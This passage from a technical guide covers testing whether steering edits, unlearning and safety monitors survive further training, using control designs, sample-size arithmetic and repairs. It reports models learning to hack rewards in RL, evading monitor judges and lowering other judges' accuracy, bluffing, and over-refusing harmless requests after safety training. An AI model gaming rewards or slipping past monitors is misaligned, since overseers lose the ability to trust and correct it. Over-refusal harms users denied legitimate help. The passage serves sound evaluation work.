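The risk for a student that starts from the same checkpoint as its teacher therefore depends on when the teacher acquired the capability. Developers can avoid a capability added by fine-tuning if they start the student from a checkpoint saved before that run. They can't avoid knowledge from pretraining this way, because every later checkpoint has it. If the teacher learned a capability during fine-tuning and then unlearned it, a student started from the earlier checkpoint might still pick up some of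 it through hidden signals in the teacher's outputs, but this combination appears to be untested.

### Choosing a student

| Student's starting weights | Relearning the forgotten capability | Hidden traits from the teacher | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original or unlearned model's | Fast | Often transfer | A short fine-tuning run |
| The unlearned model's, shrunk and with noise | Slower with more damage | Unknown | Up to 60–80% of retraining |
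| New and random | About as slow as without prior knowledge, if the teacher is good | Usually weak or absent | About the same as pretraining |

A same-start student is a reasonable choice when the developer wants to change a habit, controls all later training and can test the model after each round. The company with the flattering model is in this position. For hazardous knowledge, the evidence favours starting the student from new weights, even though this takes more computation, especially if other people will be able to fine-tune the model's weights. If the company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, it would do most of that computation anyway, and Lee and colleagues recommend unlearning in the large model first.

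New weights protect against relapse only if the training data don't teach the capability again. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the students were trained on Korean text, but only to match the teacher's predictions. Many distillation pipelines also train the student to predict the text itself. A student trained this way on Korean text would learn Korean, however well its teacher had unlearned it.

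The developer should also question the teacher in several ways before paying to train a new student. If direct questions elicit almost none of the facts but reversed questions elicit all of them, as with RMU on the Challenger disaster, the teacher can pass those facts on, and new starting weights won't prevent that.

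## Testing whether the edit survived and repairing it

If a trained model flatters in 5% of its answers, that rate may result from a working edit, from weights that have absorbed the edit, or from training data that discouraged flattery anyway. Telling these apart takes several measurements, some of which the developer has to plan before training starts.

### The on/off grid

1. Write test prompts that will not appear in the training data, and choose a judge that plays no part in the pipeline's filtering or reward.
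2. Measure how often the original model shows the behaviour, with the edit on and with it off.
3. Train the model as planned. Also train a control, a second copy that gets the same data and settings but no edit.
4. Measure both trained models with the edit on and with it off.

If the edit is on only during sampling, training both copies on the same answers would give them identical updates, so the control should instead train on answers the unedited model wrote to the same prompts. Blank and colleagues used this kind of control when they trained students on a neutral teacher's number lists. In reinforcement learning, the control samples its own answers without the edit and trains with the same reward function.

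Turning a filter off means counting the raw outputs before the filter acts. An ablation in the weights can't be switched off directly, but an engineer who kept the original matrices can approximate this by adding back what the edit removed.

As an invented case, suppose the company in the two-answer example fine-tunes on conversations in which 70% of the answers flatter. It leaves the vector on in the update pass and stops before the weights settle:

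| Model | Flattery, edit off | Flattery, edit on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 4.7% |
| Trained with the edit | 75% | 13% |
| Control, trained without the edit | 57% | 6.2% |

Rates are easier to compare as logits, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. With the edit off, training raised the edited model's logit from 0 to 1.1 and the control's from 0 to 0.29. So the data alone account for about a quarter of the change, and the rest is compensation for the edit.

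The edit still lowers the logit by 3 in every row, and its effect in percentage points grew from 45 to 62. A developer who tested only the trained model could conclude that the edit was working better than before, although flattery with the edit on had nearly tripled.

Other results suggest other explanations:

| Rate with edit on | Rate with edit off | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
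| Up | Up | Little change | Compensation |
| Down or steady | Down | Little change | Absorption |
| Moves | Moves | Moves by the same amount | Effect of the data |
| Up | Little change | Little change | Compensation by a route that the edit misses |

Two of these can happen at once, as when the model absorbs an edit against open flattery but its subtle flattery increases. Scoring the two forms separately would show this. The tests should use the system prompts from the training data and others, and more than one benchmark, since safety benchmarks can disagree. They should also check for the opposite error, such as withholding praise from good work.

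### What the weights and probes cannot settle

Checking whether the edit is still in the weights can't replace the steps above. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, every model would have passed that check, including those that had gone back to refusing. The researchers looked for the edit in matrices that write to the residual stream. Other matrices read from the stream, and training can change what they respond to without changing the edit.

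Comparing directions in the activations is no more reliable, because the refusal direction can turn by about the same angle whether the model ends up refusing nearly all harmful requests or answering most of them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B on three ordinary tasks in turn and tracked its refusal direction. Training without safety examples turned the direction to a cosine of 0.737 with the original, and the model answered 69.6% of harmful requests. One method of including safety examples turned it about as far, to 0.718, but the model answered only 1.0%. Another method left the direction almost unchanged, at 0.976, and the model answered 46.7%.

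A failed probe also does not show that a concept is gone. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to erase information about a photo's background from one layer of an image model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original linear probe scored 0.44 at that layer and a retrained one scored 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

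### The dose test

The grid can show that an edit has weakened, but not what to do about it. For steering, a dose test can help, in which the vector is applied at a range of strengths. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied vectors for 53 traits at strengths from 0 to 2.5, in steps of 0.5, and had a language model score how strongly the answers showed each trait. After training, a developer can run the same sweep twice, once with the old vector and once with a vector newly computed from the trained model.

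In the two-answer example, the logit for flattery at strength $\alpha$ is $a - b\alpha$, where $a$ is the model's habit without the edit and $b$ is the effect of one unit of the vector. The original model has $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. If training raises $a$ to 1.1, as in the grid above, the sweeps could come out in three ways:

| $b$, old vector | $b$, new vector | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Keep the old vector and raise its strength to 1.37 |
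| 1 | 3 | Replace the old vector |
| 1 | 1 | Look for another kind of repair |

With $b = 1$, holding flattery at 4.7% would take a strength of 4.1, which might well damage the answers.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a newly computed direction can have very little effect. In the original Llama-3-8B, ablating the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals. After training that included supplied refusals, ablating a newly computed direction removed only 6%. An unwanted behaviour such as flattery would be just as hard to edit if it no longer depended on one direction. They computed the direction at one fixed layer, so a developer should try several layers before giving up on steering.

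Sometimes developers can't compute a new vector to test because the trained model won't write examples of the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues had nothing to contrast when gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" answers, but a vector from a fine-tuned variant still worked in the original model. A developer whose model has almost stopped flattering users could compute a vector from an earlier version.

Published studies have left much of this undone. Glass and colleagues recommend recomputing vectors but tested neither the old direction nor a new one after training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated the new direction at each stage but not the old one. No study of steering appears to have compared an old and a new vector in the same trained model alongside an unedited control.

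### How many prompts and how many runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 prompts per model, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. The 100 prompts that Glass and colleagues used were plenty for a rise from 6% to 61%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, 100 prompts would give only about a 27% chance of detection.

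Both trained models in the grid started from the same original, so comparing the two is enough to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the training data. In the worked example, this means distinguishing 13% from 6.2%, which takes about 290 prompts per model. The prompts must all be different, because ten answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts.

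The method used to identify refusals can introduce an error as large as the effect being measured. Glass and colleagues scored 3,000 answers with a language model and again by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The search classified 63.1% as refusals and the language model 58.6%. They differed mostly because the search counted answers that gave a warning and then complied. A developer should use the same method throughout and check some of its classifications by hand.

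Testing with more prompts only measures one trained model more precisely. To judge the pipeline, a developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because the outcomes can be all or nothing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up to *Steering RL Training*, ran each experiment with ten seeds instead of the earlier study's three. On an easier set of programming problems, 60% of the unmonitored runs learned to hack. At that rate, three runs would have a 28% chance of either all hacking or all staying clean.

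If ten runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If one run in ten fails, a developer needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few developers can afford that many for a large model, so they need to test the particular model they will release, even if earlier runs went well. They should also report how many runs failed, because an average over good and bad runs may not match any single run.

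The results of supervised fine-tuning may vary less between seeds, but the order of the data can change them a great deal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their training with three seeds, the rate of harmful answers had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. When they trained Llama-3-8B on the same three tasks in six different orders, without safety examples, the final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%.

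### Re-measuring a monitor

Monitors can get worse during training. In the *Steering RL Training* runs that ended in hacking, their accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. A probe from Wong and colleagues caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as a model learned to pad biographies with false details.

Such a drop can make training increase a behaviour it would otherwise reduce. If selection favours the behaviour by a factor of 2, its ratio to clean answers shrinks to 0.64 times its previous value each round when the catch rate is 68%, but grows by a factor of 1.4 when the catch rate is 30%.

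A developer should therefore draw fresh outputs at regular intervals and label them with something better than the monitor, such as hidden tests or human reviewers. The sample must include outputs that the monitor did not flag, because these include the bad outputs it missed. If 1% of unflagged outputs are bad, labeling 300 of them will turn up about three bad ones. A second automatic judge is a weak substitute. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, models that learned to get past one judge also lowered the accuracy of three others by 30–34%.

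A probe that has lost accuracy may only need a new threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that learn to bluff on problems whose answers cannot be derived. In ten runs, the original model's probe on average scored underivable problems as derivable, but still gave them clearly lower scores than derivable ones. In other cases, retraining the probe helps. When Fel and colleagues trained a language model while penalising its reliance on a sycophancy direction, the original direction's score as a detector fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still scored perfectly.

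### Measuring how fast a capability returns

For unlearning, the grid should record relearning speed as well as accuracy. The developer fine-tunes a test copy on some of the forgotten material and counts the steps until the copy reaches a chosen accuracy on the rest.

Suppose an unlearned model needs 200 steps of retraining to reach 50% accuracy on the removed capability. After fine-tuning on customer conversations, it still fails every direct question but needs only 60 steps. The fine-tuning has made the capability easier to restore, and direct questions didn't reveal this. If a model that never had the capability needs 2,000 steps, the unlearning was shallow even before the fine-tuning.

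The developer should run these tests on the version that will be deployed. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory) restored unlearned knowledge.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what the tests found, and the evidence for the options is uneven:

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the vector | The old vector has lost its effect | A test in an image model; argument alone for steered language models |
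| Stop training on the edited model's data | Unwanted absorption | Experiments on preventing absorption; argument alone on reversing it |
| Change the pass in which the edit is on | Compensation or absorption | Experiments with related methods |
| Add data that support the edit | Compensation | Controlled experiments on refusal |
| Read probes on a frozen copy | A probe that loses accuracy | One comparison that changed two things at once |
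| Start a new student | Absorbed side effects or relapse | Experiments, mostly on small models or artificial traits |

Whichever repair a developer chooses, the grid has to be run again afterwards, since a repair can introduce its own side effects.

### Recomputing the vector or moving the edit

Recalculating a vector takes little compute, and old vectors are likely to go out of date. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated the refusal direction of three models during fine-tuning. It drifted in all of them, most sharply early on, so the first check should come soon after training starts.

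The most direct test of recomputing the direction comes from the image model. Fel and colleagues trained it to tell land birds from water birds using photos in which the background always matched the bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the model moved the background information to another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. In their sycophancy experiment, though, a fixed direction also worked.

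If the model has absorbed an edit by accident, the first step is to stop training on the edited model's outputs, which prevents further absorption but doesn't necessarily reverse it. In the two-answer example, a model that has absorbed the whole edit flatters 4.7% of the time when the edit is removed. Training on its own new answers leaves that rate unchanged on average. Training on answers from a copy saved before the absorption would bring it back to 50%, though only the calculation supports this second step.

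Moving the edit to another pass can help when the update trains the model to copy existing answers. In the worked example, if the company left the vector on during the update until the weights settled, flattery with the edit on would reach 70%. If it then turned the vector off during the update and continued training on the same data, flattery with the edit on would settle at about 10%. With reinforcement learning that uses a mean baseline, changing the update pass makes no difference on average in that example, so the company would have to change the sampling or the reward.

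Adding the unwanted trait's vector during the update can also remove a trait that a model has already learned, as Grant and colleagues showed with malicious answers. Fel and colleagues tried it in a harder case, where OLMo-3-7B became more sycophantic while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them. Filtering the data and using inoculation prompts reduced sycophancy only by also reducing useful learning, and achieved little more than a lower learning rate would have. Adding the sycophancy vector during the update worked moderately well. The best method penalised the model when its preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction. It kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved nearly all of the useful learning.

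### Adding data that support the edit

This repair has the best evidence, though the experiments used it to prevent damage rather than to undo it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared training on the supplied answers with training the model to match the original model's predictions on the same examples. For Mistral-7B, the averages over three task orders were:

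| Training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Tasks and the original model's predictions | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 |

The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rates overstate how often the model would refuse harmless requests in everyday use. Still, training on supplied answers made the model refuse two-thirds of these requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. A control with the same number of updates but no loss on the safety examples gave nearly the same results as training on the tasks alone.

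Using more harmless examples reduced the over-refusal. When the examples were split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, in the version that used both methods, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 1 to 6 points. The researchers tested this on only two task orders.

For an edit against flattery, the equivalent would be a mix of plain answers to poor work and deserved praise for good work. Matching another model's predictions also preserves that model's faults, as the 46.7% in the table shows. To keep an edit, the developer should therefore match the predictions of the edited model, not the unedited one. No experiment has tested this for flattery.

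Du and colleagues combined about 1,000 safety examples with a penalty for changing how strongly the training texts activate the refusal direction. The combination made three models safer after fine-tuning and preserved their gains on the tasks. A strong penalty throughout training reduced those gains, so they applied it mainly at the start.

### Probes on a frozen copy

A probe that reads the model during training can lose accuracy because the text changes or because the activations behind the text change. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, removes the second cause. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses this setup to judge reasoning, and notes that the copy does not write a second answer. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to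 write tasks, explains that the reward depends only on the written task, so the model can't raise it by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

Fel and colleagues report the most relevant comparison. They rewarded a language model for harmless answers, using either a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the model or probes that they kept updating. The fixed direction led to less harmful output at equal usefulness and left the trained model easier to monitor. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of freezing the copy, because the two methods differed in both the probe and the model it read.

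It is also unclear how much less reliable a live probe becomes when it affects only the reward and no gradient passes through it. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained largely reliable in that case. Wong and colleagues saw activations shift under ordinary penalties, but not when they screened flagged answers out of the update. This is a reason to use screening with a live probe, though some screened runs still learned to hack.

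A frozen copy takes up memory and requires an extra pass over every answer. It also can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the text, and it may be inaccurate on kinds of text that the original model never wrote, so fresh labels are still necessary.

### Starting a new student

If an edit's side effects have spread through the weights, or an unlearned capability keeps returning, the developer can discard the trained model and start over. If a fine-tuned model has absorbed an unwanted edit, the option that requires the least retraining is to return to a checkpoint from before the edited data and repeat the run with clean data.

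If the only available data come from an edited teacher, a student from a different model family should pick up fewer hidden side effects. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector from Qwen made Qwen's number lists easier for Qwen to predict, whereas OLMo's vector for the same trait made those lists harder for OLMo to predict. Using a closely related model as the student offers less protection. OLMo-3-7B has one version for following instructions and one for reasoning, and steering either version made the other's outputs easier to predict in every setting.

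For a capability from pretraining, the developer needs either new random weights or a partly damaged copy, as in UNDO.
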